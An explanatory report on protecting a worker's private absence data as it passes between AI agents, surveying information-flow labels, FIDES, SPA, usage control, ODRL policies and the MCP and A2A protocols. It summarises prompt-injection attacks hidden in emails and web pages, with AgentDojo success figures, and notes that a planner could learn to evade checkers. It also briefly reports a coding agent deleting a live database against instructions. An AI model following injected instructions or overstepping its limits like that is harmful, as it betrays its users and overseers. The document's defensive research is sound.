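*Protecting Privacy Using the Decentralized Label Model* (Myers and Liskov, 2000) sets out which changes to a label are safe. Any program may remove a reader or add a policy, since both make the label stricter. This fits the earlier rule that a source may narrow the subject's list but not widen it. If Priya's partner passed on news of the surgery, it could carry the label {Priya: Sam; Partner: Sam, Team}, which leaves Sam as the only permitted reader.

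### Who may relax a label

Suppose the rota agent needs to tell the booking agent that "one engineer is unavailable". The sentence contains no name or dates, but it comes from the roster, so it has the roster's label and the booking agent isn't allowed to read it. Somebody has to relax the label first, a step called declassification.

Under Myers and Liskov's rule, a program can relax only the policies of people who have given it their authority. Omar's policy already includes the booking agent, so only Priya, or a program she has authorised, can release the sentence. The program makes a copy with a wider label, and the roster stays as restricted as before.

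The rota agent should not make this decision alone. It works for the planner, who wants the visit moved and loses nothing if the firm learns too much. If it had Priya's general authority, it could release her exact dates as easily as the vague sentence. It could also misjudge how vague the sentence is. If the firm deals with only two engineers and received an email from Omar this morning, it will know that Priya is the absent one.

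A safer arrangement gives the authority to a very small program. In an example from Myers and Liskov, Bob wants to prepare his tax return with software called WebTax. He doesn't want WebTax to leak his finances, and its maker doesn't want him to see its secret database. Intermediate results carry both owners' policies, so neither side can read them. One short routine has the maker's authority to release the finished form to Bob, and the rest of the program has no authority. In a similar example from their 1997 paper, patients trust a program to remove identifying details from their records before researchers receive them.

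Priya could likewise authorise a program that can output only "One engineer is unavailable on the day of your visit." Her answer to Sam's question about whether a client may know she is away could serve as the authorisation. A person would still need to check the wording once, but no language model could then change it.

The model puts few conditions on what owners release. *Decentralized Delimited Release* criticises it for letting owners declassify their own part of a label arbitrarily, and gives the example of two web services that will each share an address book only if the other does too. Priya might also set a condition, such as telling the firm only if it won't move the visit without being given a reason. A list of readers can't express such a condition, so the releasing program would have to check it.

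### Why language models collect labels

In an ordinary program, a tracker can record that a total came from two particular numbers. A language model processes its whole context at once, and any word in it may affect any word of the answer. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026), a position paper by researchers at Google, Nvidia and several universities, treats separating these influences as an open research challenge. Without a solution, the safe assumption is that an answer depends on everything the model has read, so the answer gets every label attached to that material.

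This quickly becomes impractical. Suppose Sam's assistant reads its note about Priya's surgery in the morning, and in the afternoon Sam uses the same conversation to invite the team to lunch. The invitation doesn't mention Priya, but it inherits the note's label, so the software wouldn't send it to anyone but Sam.

A simple calculation shows how fast the permitted readers disappear. Suppose an answer draws on 10 inputs, and each input allows a random half of 20 agents. Any one agent has a 1 in 2 chance of being on each list, so the expected number on all ten lists is:

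20 × (1/2)¹⁰ = 20/1,024 ≈ 0.02

In about 98% of such cases, no agent could read the answer. With only five inputs, the expected number of agents able to read it would already be down to 0.6. Real limits overlap more than random ones. If all ten people accept the rota agent, for example, it stays on the list however many inputs the software adds. But a single refusal removes the booking agent, and an agent that reads an inbox will have far more than ten inputs. People who are repeatedly blocked for no good reason are likely to approve everything or turn the tracker off.

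### How FIDES keeps labels out of the conversation

Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, built a system called FIDES at Microsoft that reduces this problem by showing the model less. Each item has a confidentiality label, which can list its permitted readers, and an integrity label, which records whether an untrusted source could have influenced it. If the rota agent ran on FIDES, it could handle the client visit as follows:

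1. The planner asks the agent to deal with client visits that clash with absences. FIDES treats this request as trusted and public, so the conversation starts with the least restrictive label.
2. The agent calls a tool that reads the roster, and the result arrives with its label.
3. Adding the roster to the conversation would make the conversation's label stricter. FIDES instead stores the roster in a variable, and the model sees only a name such as #roster_1.
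4. If the agent needs something from the roster, it can send a question to a second, isolated model that has no tools. The answer goes into a new variable with the combined label of the roster and the conversation.
5. The agent can pass a variable to a tool without reading it. It can also inspect the variable, but this adds the variable's label to the conversation.
6. Before each tool call, FIDES fills in the contents of any variables and checks their labels. Everyone who will receive a message must be a permitted reader of its contents. For consequential actions, FIDES can also require that untrusted data did not influence the decision to act.

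An attempt to send #roster_1 to the booking agent fails at the last step, whatever prompted the model to try. The sending agent can still send the roster to the planner, even though the main model has never read it.

FIDES guarantees explicit secrecy, meaning that it stops restricted data from reaching the wrong recipient but does not stop an observer from inferring information from the agent's choice of actions. When a request to move the visit arrives, the firm may still guess that someone is away. Costa and colleagues accept this gap because closing it would prevent an agent from doing almost anything visible to outsiders once it has read something confidential.

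The researchers tested FIDES on AgentDojo, a set of 97 simulated office, travel, banking and Slack tasks with 36 attacks. In these attacks, emails or web pages contain malicious instructions. With GPT-4o and no label checks, 152 attacks succeeded against an ordinary agent and 21 against FIDES, after the researchers removed misjudged cases. With the checks on, none succeeded against either. The table shows the percentage of tasks that the agents completed without attacks.

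| Agent | Office | Travel | Banking | Slack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, no checks | 75.0 | 70.0 | 98.8 | 93.3 |
| Ordinary, with checks | 37.0 | 73.0 | 37.5 | 20.0 |
| FIDES, with checks | 59.0 | 41.0 | 52.5 | 47.6 |

With the checks on, FIDES completed on average 8 percentage points more tasks than the ordinary agent, and 16 points more when both used o1, a stronger reasoning model. It did worse than the ordinary agent on travel tasks because the checks rarely blocked that agent there, so hiding data only made the work more confusing. With o1, FIDES's score on travel tasks rose from 41% to 68%, and newer models may handle variables even better.

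These figures are weak evidence of how well an agent could arrange cover without seeing Priya's dates, because in the tests FIDES hid data only when it was untrusted, not when it was confidential. Hiding data can also cause mistakes. In one banking task, the agent had to change a password if it found a suspicious transaction. It never inspected the variables containing the transaction descriptions, so it picked out a transaction by its size and changed the password. The agent broke no rule, but a rota agent that guessed in the same way could move the wrong visit.

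### Ways to give an answer fewer labels

Hiding data doesn't help when the agent has to read it, but software can drop inputs that didn't influence the answer. Costa and colleagues describe a method by Siddiqui and others that works out which inputs influenced an answer, then generates the answer again from those inputs alone. If only two of the ten inputs mattered, the expected number of permitted agents would rise from 0.02 to 5. The answer has to be regenerated because a version written without Priya's dates can't contain them, whereas deleting her label from the first answer would rely on a guess that her dates hadn't influenced it. The method can't help with a roster that depends on her dates.

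Another remedy is to grade labels by how much information an answer can hold. In FIDES, a yes-or-no answer ranks below a choice from a fixed list, which ranks below free text. A policy can then allow a yes-or-no answer from a source whose free text it would block.

This works well against malicious instructions, because an attacker can do little with one word. It protects secrets less well, because one word can answer "Is Priya having surgery?" and five yes-or-no questions can identify any day in March, since 2⁵ is 32. A system should release a short answer only if Priya has accepted the question, and should limit how many related questions anyone can ask.

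A third option is to use a separate model to check whether a message reveals anything sensitive. *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* (Shim, Karim and colleagues, 2026) presents FlowSeal, a system that stores the owner and authorised recipients of each sensitive record. It tracks which records the agent has read, and a summary of two records needs authorisation for both. When the agent writes to someone whose status is unknown, the checking model compares the message with those records and returns only "safe" or "blocked". Sam's lunch invitation would go out because nothing in it comes from the note about surgery.

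Across the tests, FlowSeal leaked between 0% and 3.3% of sensitive items, a large gain in privacy. It completed 72.4% of harmless tasks, slightly fewer than the 75.9% for the best of the other defences. But the formal guarantee holds only if the checking model blocks every message it should. The checker also has strict instructions to block anything it could derive from a protected record, so "one engineer is unavailable" would still need Priya's authorisation.

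### Checking a complete plan before acting

*SPA* (Girrens and Wang, 2026) avoids much of the uncertainty about what influenced what by making the agent commit to a plan. The planning model writes every step before any tool runs, and never sees the results. It writes the plan in a small language with six kinds of step, including conditions and loops. Software then traces labels through the whole plan and rejects it before any step runs if a tool would receive data it isn't cleared for. The model doesn't get a second try, because repeated attempts could teach it how to get past the checker.

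A plan may send text to an isolated model for summarising, but the summary keeps the labels of everything that went into it. Results that SPA stores for later requests also keep their labels. A later planner sees only a description of a stored result, and when the plan retrieves the result, the original label comes with it. If Sam asks his assistant in April to reuse a result stored in March, Priya's limits would still apply.

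SPA also covers the implicit flows that FIDES does not. As in Fenton's remedy, every step that runs under a condition takes on the condition's label. For example, a plan might read the roster and, if the engineer is away, ask the firm to move the visit. The request depends on Priya's dates, so SPA would reject the plan even if the message contained only "Could we meet in April instead?" Read normally, her permission record allows this request, because it forbids passing on the dates but not acting on them. A strict tracker cannot distinguish the two, so Priya would have to authorise the request as a release.

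SPA also gives each tool a single policy, so in her case a general mail tool would have the same clearance whether it was sending mail to the planner or to the firm. The organisation would need a separate tool for each audience.

No attacks succeeded against SPA on AgentDojo, and 0.2% succeeded on a version with several linked requests. Switching on the label checks reduced completed tasks from 53.0% to 29.0% on the original tasks and from 62.5% to 35.3% on the linked ones. Girrens and Wang attribute this mainly to integrity checks, which reject plans that act on outside information, even though ordinary office work constantly requires doing so. Confidentiality checks alone might block fewer tasks, but the headline results don't separate the two kinds of check. The checks reduced the reuse of stored results much less. When an earlier result was available, later plans retrieved it 89.9% of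 the time with the checks and 95.4% without them.

### Finding reworded information afterwards

Some systems estimate what influenced a message instead of assuming that everything did. Cai, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Ghost in the Agent*, describe NeuroTaint, which examines an agent's log after it has finished. For each sensitive action, such as sending an email, it looks for traces of earlier sources in several ways:

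- It adds a unique code to incoming text and checks whether the code turns up in the output.
- It looks for shared wording.
- It compares meanings, first with the whole source and then with small sections of it.
- If it finds nothing, it asks a language model whether the agent would have done the same thing had the source contained something neutral.

The last test checks for implicit flows. For example, it could check whether the rota agent would still have written to the firm if the roster had shown no absences. NeuroTaint also saves its tracking data with each stored memory, so it can connect a message to something the agent read days earlier.

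Cai and colleagues tested NeuroTaint on 400 scenarios across 20 agent frameworks. In half of them, information from a source reached or influenced a sensitive action. NeuroTaint found 187 of these 200 cases and raised 16 false alarms, while the researchers' version of FIDES found 108 and raised 106. Their F1 scores, which account for both missed cases and false alarms, were 0.928 and 0.522 out of a possible 1.

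That comparison overstates NeuroTaint's advantage. The researchers built the benchmark around the kinds of flow that NeuroTaint looks for. The FIDES baseline cautiously treats any path from a source to an action as a likely flow, so false alarms are expected. It also flagged nothing in four of the frameworks, which accounts for 40 of its 92 misses and may be due more to how it connected to those frameworks than to its use of labels.

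Most of NeuroTaint's misses involved information the agent had paraphrased repeatedly or retrieved from memory much later. For example, an agent might rewrite "Priya is away for surgery" as "a colleague is recovering" and then as "we're short-handed until spring". Most of the false alarms came from text on the same topic as a source, or from facts a model could state without the source.

An audit after the event could show Sam where Priya's information went and help him find copies to delete, but it can't stop a message from reaching the outside firm. A sensible combination would use strict labels to block the most sensitive facts and an auditor to look for leaks of everything else.

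### Rules for databases and approvals

Tracking is much easier when the information is in a database, because each result comes from particular rows. *Data Flow Control* (Summers and Wu, 2026) lets an organisation write rules about which rows a query may combine or release. The software rewrites each query so that the database checks the rules while running it. Recording the full origin of every result can slow a query by between 20% and a factor of 10,000, but this approach added roughly 0% to query time on five database systems.

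One of their examples comes close to tracking consent. A hospital lets a doctor see customer profiles and health records separately, but forbids joining the two unless a consent record exists. Priya's employer could keep absences, client visits and permissions in three tables. When an agent asked for a list of clashes to send to the firm, the rule would require a matching permission for each absence, so the list would leave out Priya's row.

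Rules can also cover totals. US federal statisticians require every figure in a public report to combine data from at least three people. Such a rule would block "one engineer is unavailable" because it describes only one person, whom the firm could easily identify.

A database can run the same query in several ways, and a rule must give the same answer whichever way the database uses. Summers and Wu therefore apply rules to the combinations of input rows behind each result, which stay the same however the query runs. Their method doesn't yet cover queries that depend on something being missing, such as "Which engineers have no absence in March?" A planner would probably ask that kind of question most often. The protection also covers only one query at a time, so something else has to track the result once it enters a model's context.

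Rules over a whole run can take in more than one agent. In Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues (2026), in *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, a monitor called FORGE keeps a graph of which messages, tool results and approvals may have influenced each action. It checks the graph against rules in Datalog before the action takes place. Two rules in their style could protect Priya's dates:

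```
UsesDates(e) :- DependsOn(e, earlier), UsesDates(earlier).
Deny(a)      :- ExternalSend(a), UsesDates(a), not ApprovedByPriya(a).
```

Under the first rule, anything that depends on her dates counts as using them, through any number of handoffs. The second blocks a message to an outsider if it uses her dates and she hasn't approved it. An ordinary list of readers can't express the need for approval. On AgentDojo, FORGE was about as secure as information flow control and completed substantially more tasks. But FORGE has to observe every agent in the chain, and a tracker inside Priya's office can't see what the outside firm's agents do.

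### What labels leave out

Every label depends on a trustworthy system to enforce it. Myers and Liskov point out that if WebTax ran on a computer that Bob controlled, he could copy the secret database. Similarly, the outside firm's software can ignore any label that arrives with a message. The list of people behind each address also has to be accurate. Myers and Liskov give the example of a printer whose output several people can read. The equivalent for agents is a shared mailbox that is recorded as belonging to one person.

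A label also covers only some of Priya's limits. The label {Priya: Sam, Rota} controls who receives her dates, but it can't restrict the planner to using them for arranging cover or make anyone delete them after 28 March. Those limits need rules that continue to bind the recipient after the dates have been shared.

A label also can't show whether the limit itself is right. Labels would enforce Priya's limits, but they would just as faithfully enforce the managers' custom of sharing which employees are trying to have children. The logical rules for contextual integrity have the same problem. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* points out that enforcing a policy doesn't show that it captures what people intended. Palumbo and colleagues assume that whoever wrote the rules got them right.

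## How can purposes and duties bind a recipient after the data is sent?

Priya's limits on purpose and time apply after delivery, when the dates are on a system that neither she nor Sam controls. Usage control covers this stage with rules that govern data while a recipient has it. Researchers have good ways to write such rules, but making a distant recipient obey them is harder, and every method relies on trusting somebody.

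### From one check to continuing control

Under traditional access control, software checks a user's rights before opening a file and usually doesn't check again while the file is open. Park and Sandhu (2004), in *The UCONABC Usage Control Model*, proposed basing each decision on three kinds of test. Authorisations check the attributes of the user and the data against a set of rules. Obligations are actions the user must perform, such as accepting terms. Conditions are facts about the surroundings, such as the time or the user's location. Software can run each test before use begins and repeat it during use.

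| Test | Before the rota agent opens the dates | While it has them open |
|---|---|---|
| Authorisation | The agent works for the planner | The planner still has that job |
| Obligation | The agent records why it wants the dates | The agent logs each use |
| Condition | It is 28 March or earlier | It is still 28 March or earlier |

If a test fails halfway through, the software ends the access.

Unlike a fixed list of readers, attributes can also change as a result of use. In one of Park and Sandhu's examples, a music library charges a member a dollar an hour and updates the member's total after each track. Priya's dates could have an attribute called "cover arranged". When the rota agent books a replacement engineer, the software would set it to "yes" and refuse later requests for the dates, even if 28 March is still two weeks away.

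The model has three parties: the consumer (the recipient), who uses the data; the provider (the source), who supplies it; and the "identifiee" (the subject), whom it is about. Park and Sandhu would ideally give all three a part in the decision, but their core model covers only the consumer's requests.

It also leaves out duties that don't depend on a request, such as Priya's deletion rule. After 28 March the rota agent has no reason to request her dates, so no test would run. The employer's software could refuse every later request, as the model requires, and still keep the dates forever. Ending an agent's access also doesn't remove data already in a language model's context or in a summary it has written.

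*Runtime Governance for AI Agents* (Kaptein, Khan and Podstavnychy, 2026) applies continuing checks to agents. Before each step, the proposed software would estimate the probability of a violation from the agent's identity, its actions so far, its proposed next action and the state of the organisation. In one example, a bank's advisory agent reads about a pending deal and then delegates a task to a trading agent. Each agent stays within its own permissions, but together they may breach the barrier between the two departments, so the monitor has to track both. The proposal is conceptual, and the paper reports no experiments. Like FORGE, such a monitor couldn't cover the outside firm's agents.

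### Policies that travel with the data

A sticky policy is a usage policy bound to the data so that it travels with every copy. Karjoth, Schunter and Waidner proposed the idea in 2002. According to *Sticky Policies* (Pearson and Casassa Mont, 2011), the 2002 proposal included no strong way to attach the policy, so a recipient could discard it.

Encryption makes the policy harder to ignore. In Pearson and Casassa Mont's scheme, an independent organisation called a trust authority controls the key. Sam's assistant could use the scheme to send Priya's dates to the rota agent:

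1. The assistant writes the policy, creates a random key and encrypts the dates with it.
2. It combines the key with a hash of the policy, a short code that changes if anyone edits the text. It encrypts the pair so that only the trust authority can open it, and signs the result.
3. The rota agent receives the encrypted dates and the policy, but can't read the dates. It forwards the policy and the encrypted key to the authority.
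4. The authority checks whether the rota agent meets the terms. It may require a signed promise, consult a blacklist or test the software on the agent's computer.
5. If the authority is satisfied, it re-encrypts the key and the hash for the rota agent, which can then confirm that nobody has altered the policy and decrypt the dates.

The authority handles the key but doesn't need to receive the dates. If Sam doesn't want to rely on one authority, his assistant can split the key among several so that, for example, any three of five must cooperate to release it. The assistant can also encrypt the dates and the reason with different keys. A recipient that passes the data on may add its own restrictions to the policy.

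*Towards Accountable Management of Privacy and Identity Information* (Casassa Mont, Pearson and Bramhall, 2003) earlier described this kind of protection as "strong but not impregnable". Its version used identifier-based encryption, in which the policy text can serve as the encryption key. The authority creates the matching decryption key only when a recipient asks for it and passes the checks.

The main weakness is that the binding ends when the recipient decrypts the data. A recipient that promised to delete the dates can then copy them into another file. The authority's log would prove that the recipient made the promise, but not that it broke it. This problem arises almost immediately with agents, because an ordinary language model needs readable text.

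Software could put the policy into the model's prompt along with the dates. Baracaldo (2026), in *From Alignment to Access Control*, calls this "Pretty Please" enforcement, because the model may not comply. In one of Baracaldo's examples, a coding agent deleted a company's live database despite clear instructions not to change anything. A sticky policy, like a permission record, therefore needs software outside the model to enforce it.

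That software also has to be able to interpret the policy. In Pearson and Casassa Mont's scheme, organisations publish a list of the policies they support, and people choose from it and fill in details such as a deletion date. If "only to arrange cover" isn't on the employer's list, Priya has to accept a broader purpose or withhold her dates.

### Priya's limits in ODRL

W3C's ODRL, introduced earlier as a standard for expressing policies, can represent most of what Priya asked for. This is a simplified policy for the planner's copy of her dates, with 2027 as the year:

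```
{
  "@type": "Agreement",
  "target": "priya-absence-dates",
  "assigner": "priya",
  "assignee": "rota-planner",
  "conflict": "prohibit",
  "permission": [{
    "action": "use",
    "constraint": [
      { "leftOperand": "purpose", "operator": "eq",
        "rightOperand": "arranging-cover" },
      { "leftOperand": "dateTime", "operator": "lt",
        "rightOperand": "2027-03-29" }
    ]
  }],
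  "prohibition": [{ "action": "distribute" }],
  "obligation": [{
    "action": "delete",
    "constraint": [
      { "leftOperand": "dateTime", "operator": "gteq",
        "rightOperand": "2027-03-29" }
    ]
  }]
}
```

The assigner sets the terms and the assignee accepts them. The reason for her absence would have its own policy, with Sam as the assignee and the same ban on distribution.

Suppose that on 20 March the rota agent asks to send the dates to the outside firm and gives its purpose as arranging cover. The software that evaluates the policy would work through the request like this:

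1. The request concerns Priya's dates and comes from an agent that works for the planner, so this policy applies.
2. ODRL treats distribution as a form of use. The stated purpose matches and it is not yet 29 March, so the permission covers the request.
3. The prohibition on distribution covers it too.
4. The "conflict" line gives priority to the prohibition, so the software refuses.

Without that line, ODRL's default would void the whole policy when two rules conflict. If the agent had instead asked to read the dates to find a replacement engineer, only the permission would have applied and the software would have allowed the request.

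The effect of the deletion rule depends on its place in the policy. In W3C's work on formal semantics, a duty can be an obligation, a condition, a consequence or a remedy. A duty inside the permission is a condition, so the planner would have to delete the dates before using them. Priya needs an obligation attached to the policy itself, which W3C's *ODRL Vocabulary & Expression 2.2* also allows.

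The term "arranging-cover" is invented. Groups can define extra vocabulary in what ODRL calls a profile, but W3C requires any software that processes such a policy to understand the profile. Even a shared term would leave it unclear whether moving a client visit counts as arranging cover. A larger weakness in the evaluation above is that the software accepted the agent's stated purpose without checking it.

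### The same action can serve two purposes

Software can check a date against a clock and a recipient against a list, but it has no similar way to check a purpose. The log entry looks the same whether the planner opens Priya's dates to arrange cover or to judge her attendance. Investigators face the same difficulty when they apply legal limits on purpose. *Privacy through Accountability* describes a program that audits logs against privacy rules, checking some parts automatically, such as time limits, but leaving purposes for people to check by other means.

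Earlier methods mostly assumed that someone had already labelled each action with its purpose. *Formalizing and Enforcing Purpose Restrictions in Privacy Policies* (Tschantz, Datta and Wing, 2012) instead defines an action as being for a purpose if it is part of a plan for achieving that purpose as well as possible.

In one example, a hospital physician also owns a private practice that analyses X-rays. The physician sends a patient's record to the practice, and hospital policy allows this only for treatment. An auditor wants to know whether the real purpose was profit.

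The auditor first models the physician's options as a Markov decision process, a standard mathematical model of planning under uncertainty. It lists the possible situations, the actions available in each, the probability of each result, and a reward for how well each action serves the purpose. If ρᵢ is the reward at step i, the best plan maximises the expected value of

ρ₀ + γρ₁ + γ²ρ₂ + …

where γ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. The plan must also contain no unnecessary steps.

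In the model, a diagnosis is worth 12. After an X-ray, the physician can diagnose immediately with probability 0.9. Otherwise the physician has to send the record to the private practice, whose test succeeds with probability 0.8. Suppose the log shows that the physician sent the record even though the X-ray had already made the diagnosis clear. With γ at 0.9, diagnosing immediately is worth 0.9 × 12 = 10.8, while sending the record first is worth 0.81 × 12 = 9.72. A physician planning only for treatment would not have sent the record, so the auditor has found a violation.

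If the X-ray was unclear, sending the record was the best plan for treatment. But it was also the best plan for making money, and the log can't show which of the two the physician had in mind. What an audit can establish depends on how the rule is worded:

| Rule | The actions fit no good plan for the named purpose | The actions fit such a plan |
|---|---|---|
| Use only for treatment | Violation | Inconclusive |
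| Never use for personal profit | Compliance | Inconclusive |

Priya's rule, "only to arrange cover", is worded like the first one, so an audit might catch the planner misusing her dates, but it could never rule out misuse.

Tschantz and colleagues also tested whether their definition matches ordinary usage by analysing answers from 187 people about a case worker who shared a patient's record under a treatment-only rule. When the case worker had planned to treat the patient but the treatment failed, 95% said the case worker had obeyed the rule. When the plan was to cut costs but the treatment happened to succeed, 71% said the case worker had broken it. Most people evidently judge purpose by the plan rather than the result, although the questions mentioned plans, which may have encouraged this.

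### What this means for agents

Under this definition, an auditor can check an agent's log for steps that the permitted task did not need. If the rota agent opened Priya's March dates and then her absences for the past three years, opening the older records would suggest another purpose, because they don't help anyone cover a fortnight in March. If it opened only the March dates, the log would be inconclusive.

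However, the method assumes that the audited party plans well. Agents often take unnecessary steps by mistake, so an extra step is weaker evidence against the rota agent than against an experienced physician. An auditor could rerun the agent on the permitted task alone and see whether it opens the old records again. Kaptein and colleagues point out that the same agent can take different paths on the same task, so the auditor would need many runs. The agent's explanation may also help, but it is no more conclusive than the physician's.

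Building the model is also difficult, because somebody has to assign a number to how well every action serves every relevant purpose. The calculations can be slow too. In one set of tests about a physician deciding whether to read patients' records, a single audit of a model with 16,250 states took between four and seventy minutes on a small laptop of the time. In *Purpose Restrictions on Information Use*, Tschantz, Datta and Wing later extended the theory from actions to the use of information. This is closer to Priya's concern, since the planner could misuse her dates just by using them in its reasoning.

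A simpler approach is to check what somebody asked an agent to do, without considering motives. *Intent-Governed Tool Authorization for AI Agents* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) describes a system that turns each request into a short-lived certificate listing the permitted actions and data. If a user asks for a summary of this month's records, the certificate allows reading and summarising. The software hides the export tool from the model and blocks an export if the model attempts one anyway. Only the user's own message can create a certificate, so instructions hidden in an attachment cannot authorise any action.

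In 306 trials with real models, the full system completed no unsafe actions, but it accepted some unsafe proposals as drafts for later review, at rates of 9% to 27%. Zhu and Wang identify the main remaining problem as certificates that do not match the request precisely enough.

This method would stop the rota agent from going beyond the planner's request, but the planner's purpose may differ from Priya's. If the planner asked for a report on her attendance, the certificate would allow the agent to use her dates for it. Certificates can only narrow an organisation's standing rules, so the employer would also need one that allows the dates only in requests about cover. Someone could still misdescribe a request, but they would leave a false statement in the log.

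### Making a distant recipient comply

Suppose Priya agrees that the outside firm may learn her dates, but only to move the visit. Her employer has four main ways to hold the firm to that limit.

| Method | Who must be trusted | Copying it cannot stop |
|---|---|---|
| Contract | The firm to keep its promise, and the employer to enforce it | Any copying |
| Audit log | Whoever writes the log, and the auditor | Copies made outside the logged system, or before anyone reads the log |
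| Trusted hardware | The maker of the chip, and whoever approved the software | Anything the approved software displays or sends out |
| Computing where the data sits | The organisation that runs the computation, and whoever approves the questions | Copies of the answers, and what someone can infer from them |

A contract is the cheapest option and can cover any purpose the parties can put into words. But Priya would not normally be a party to it, and her employer may never discover a breach. Pearson and Casassa Mont present technical controls as an addition to contracts rather than a replacement.

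Audit logs make breaches easier to discover, and they are more useful if each entry shows why the agent believed it could act. *JustAct* (Esterhuyse, Müller and van Binsbergen, 2025) is based on this idea. It describes a system in which agents from different organisations justify their actions with agreements and statements. Agreements are shared rules that the participants settle in advance and seldom change. Statements are claims that individual agents make as they work and send only to those who need them.

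The employer and the firm might agree that nobody may send an absence date without a statement from the person who will be away. The rota agent would then have to attach Priya's statement when it sends her dates. Any auditor who sees both the agreement and the statement will reach the same conclusion about whether the message is permitted. The researchers also proved that nobody can later overturn a justified action by adding statements or changing the agreement. This protects an agent that relied on Priya's permission in good faith.

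The agents don't all need to see every policy, and this matters because a policy can itself reveal a secret. In one of the paper's examples, a rule requires a company to show that a patient named Pam consented to the use of the file cancer_patient_55.csv. Anyone who reads the rule learns something about Pam's health. A public ledger of everyone's permissions would have the same problem.

Esterhuyse and colleagues implemented the framework and used it to reproduce scenarios from Brane, an existing system for processing medical data across organisations. They checked the framework's formal properties with a proof assistant. But a valid justification shows only that an action was allowed. If someone at the firm copies Priya's dates into a private notebook, no agent will record or justify the action.

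Trusted hardware can prevent some misuse. A chip in the recipient's computer reports which software is running, and the trust authority releases the key only to an approved program. That program could then block export of the dates and delete them on time. Pearson and Casassa Mont reviewed such protection and found that the available options scaled poorly or required too much of recipients' hardware and operating systems. A chip also cannot stop an employee from photographing the screen.

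The remaining method is to leave the data where it is and let others query it. Organisations often do this through a data space, a shared system in which members exchange or use data under common rules. *Developing an Operational Model for an Internet of Data-Based Trusted Data Space* (Dong, Tian and colleagues, 2026) reports that many cities, companies and industries in China have set up data spaces, and designs one for vocational colleges. An employer could compare a job's requirements with students' skills inside a protected environment, without seeing the underlying records. The system would enforce limits set by the colleges, log each request and end access when the computation finishes.

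The design gives separate rights to students and to the colleges that supply their data. Students could see who has access to their data and revoke that access. The usage figures are only projections, though. Employers would also still have to promise not to keep results longer than agreed or pass them on.

Priya's employer could use the same approach on a small scale. The firm's booking agent would ask, "Can an engineer visit on 18 March?" and receive only "yes" or "no". The firm would never hold her dates, so it would have nothing to delete on 29 March. The employer would still need to limit repeated questions, as with other yes-or-no answers, but it could make most of them unnecessary by offering a few available days in April.

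### A purpose vocabulary already in use

Genomic research has a working system for attaching purposes to data. People who give DNA samples sign consent forms, which may allow any research or only research on one disease. Committees traditionally read those forms and compared them with each researcher's proposal. The Data Use Ontology (DUO), a standard from the Global Alliance for Genomics and Health, replaces much of the forms' wording with shared codes.

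A main code gives the permitted purpose, such as general research, health research or research on a named disease. Other codes add conditions, such as non-commercial use only, ethics approval or a time limit. The purposes form a hierarchy, so software can determine that a dataset open to any health research can be used for a diabetes study but not for an ancestry study.

Lawson, Cabili and colleagues reported in 2021 that data holders had used DUO to label more than 200,000 datasets worldwide, and that the Broad and Sanger Institutes, two large genomics centres, had adopted it. Cabili, Lawson and colleagues also tested software that year that matches datasets with proposals. DUO could express the limits on 118 of 123 datasets and the aims of all 52 proposals. The software's decisions agreed with the committee's in every case compared. The datasets were selected from one institute, so other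 collections may be harder to encode.

DUO mainly governs who gets access. Its codes would not stop a team approved for diabetes research from downloading the data and studying something else. Data holders rely on signed agreements to prevent this, and the researchers' institutions have a reputation to protect. An outside firm that receives one engineer's dates has much less to lose by misusing them.

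The vocabulary works partly because research purposes are fairly standard and applicants have to describe theirs in writing. Office purposes are less standard, but an employer could still define a short list for absence data, such as arranging cover, paying wages and managing sick leave. Priya could then choose "arranging cover" when she told Sam her dates, and the label would have the same meaning in both the planner's software and the firm's.

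## What do current agent protocols carry about permission?

Priya's choice of "arranging cover" protects her only if it is passed along with her dates from one program to the next. Two open standards now define many of the messages between such programs: the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which connects agents to tools and data, and Agent2Agent (A2A), which connects agents to one another. *Privacy Preference Controls for Agentic Systems* (Kochar, Sugsavanvit and colleagues, 2026) reports that, of 22 large technology and AI companies, 16 use MCP in their own products and five use A2A.

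Neither protocol has a standard field for a subject's limits. Both let developers add one, but nothing obliges the next agent to read it.

### Messages to tools

Suppose the rota agent uses the Model Context Protocol (MCP) to reach the company's mail system. According to the protocol's *Overview* (2026), the agent's request has an identifier, the name of a method (here, a call to a tool) and parameters, such as the address and text of an email. The mail system's server returns a result or an error.

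The parameters can include a field called `_meta`, which holds information about the request. The specification reserves some names in this field for the protocol version, the client program's name and abilities, progress reports, logging and tracing. None of them covers whose information the request contains, what the recipient may use it for or when it expires. Developers can add their own names, with a prefix that identifies their organisation, so Priya's employer could put a permission record in `_meta`.

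The rota agent would have to attach Priya's limits to every call. The July 2026 revision removed sessions, according to the Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026), and each request must now contain everything the server needs to process it. If the agent leaves the limits out of a call, the server should not assume that limits sent with an earlier call still apply.

MCP's authorisation rules cover whether a client may use a server over the web. Tools that run on the same machine get their credentials from their environment instead. The client reports its own name in `_meta`, and the specification advises against relying on that name for security. A server that has to enforce "planner only" therefore needs other proof of who is calling.

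### Messages to other agents

Google released A2A in April 2025. As Ghumare (2026), in *A2A v1.0*, recounts, the project froze version 1.0 in March 2026 and in August joined the foundation that also hosts MCP. The protocol standardises four things:

- An Agent Card describes what an agent can do, where to reach it and how to log in.
- A message contains text, files, links or structured data.
- A task is a piece of work with an identifier, a state such as "working" or "completed", and a history.
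- An artifact is what the task produces, such as a finished rota.

The *Agent2Agent (A2A) Protocol Specification* provides a free-form metadata map, and developers can publish extensions that define what goes in it. An extension could define a permission record. But extensions are off by default, as Aion's *what are extensions* explains, and an agent can ignore one that it doesn't support.

An agent can mark an extension as required on its own card and reject clients that don't use it, but a client has no matching flag for the messages it sends. Although Google's *A2A Extensions* presents extensions as a way for clients to add requirements too, Sam's assistant can't make the rota agent reject a message when the rota agent doesn't understand its permission record. The assistant has to check the rota agent's card first and withhold the dates if the extension isn't listed.

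Authorisation in A2A covers whether a client may use an agent or see a task. *A2ABREAK* (Lotfi, Rahman and colleagues, 2026), a security analysis of the protocol, points out that each agent authenticates only to the next one and that the original person's identity does not travel down the chain. When the rota agent writes to the booking agent, the outside firm can confirm that the message came from the employer's system, but not that the request started with Sam or that Priya agreed to it.

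A2A also hides an agent's plans, memory and tools from the agents it works with ("opaque execution" in the specification). This suits companies that want to cooperate without exposing their systems to each other, but the sender can't check what happens to the data. Sam's assistant can see that the task is complete, but not whether the rota agent saved Priya's dates. The receiving agent may also keep a history for a group of related tasks and let new tasks draw on it, so dates sent to arrange cover could appear in a task with another purpose.

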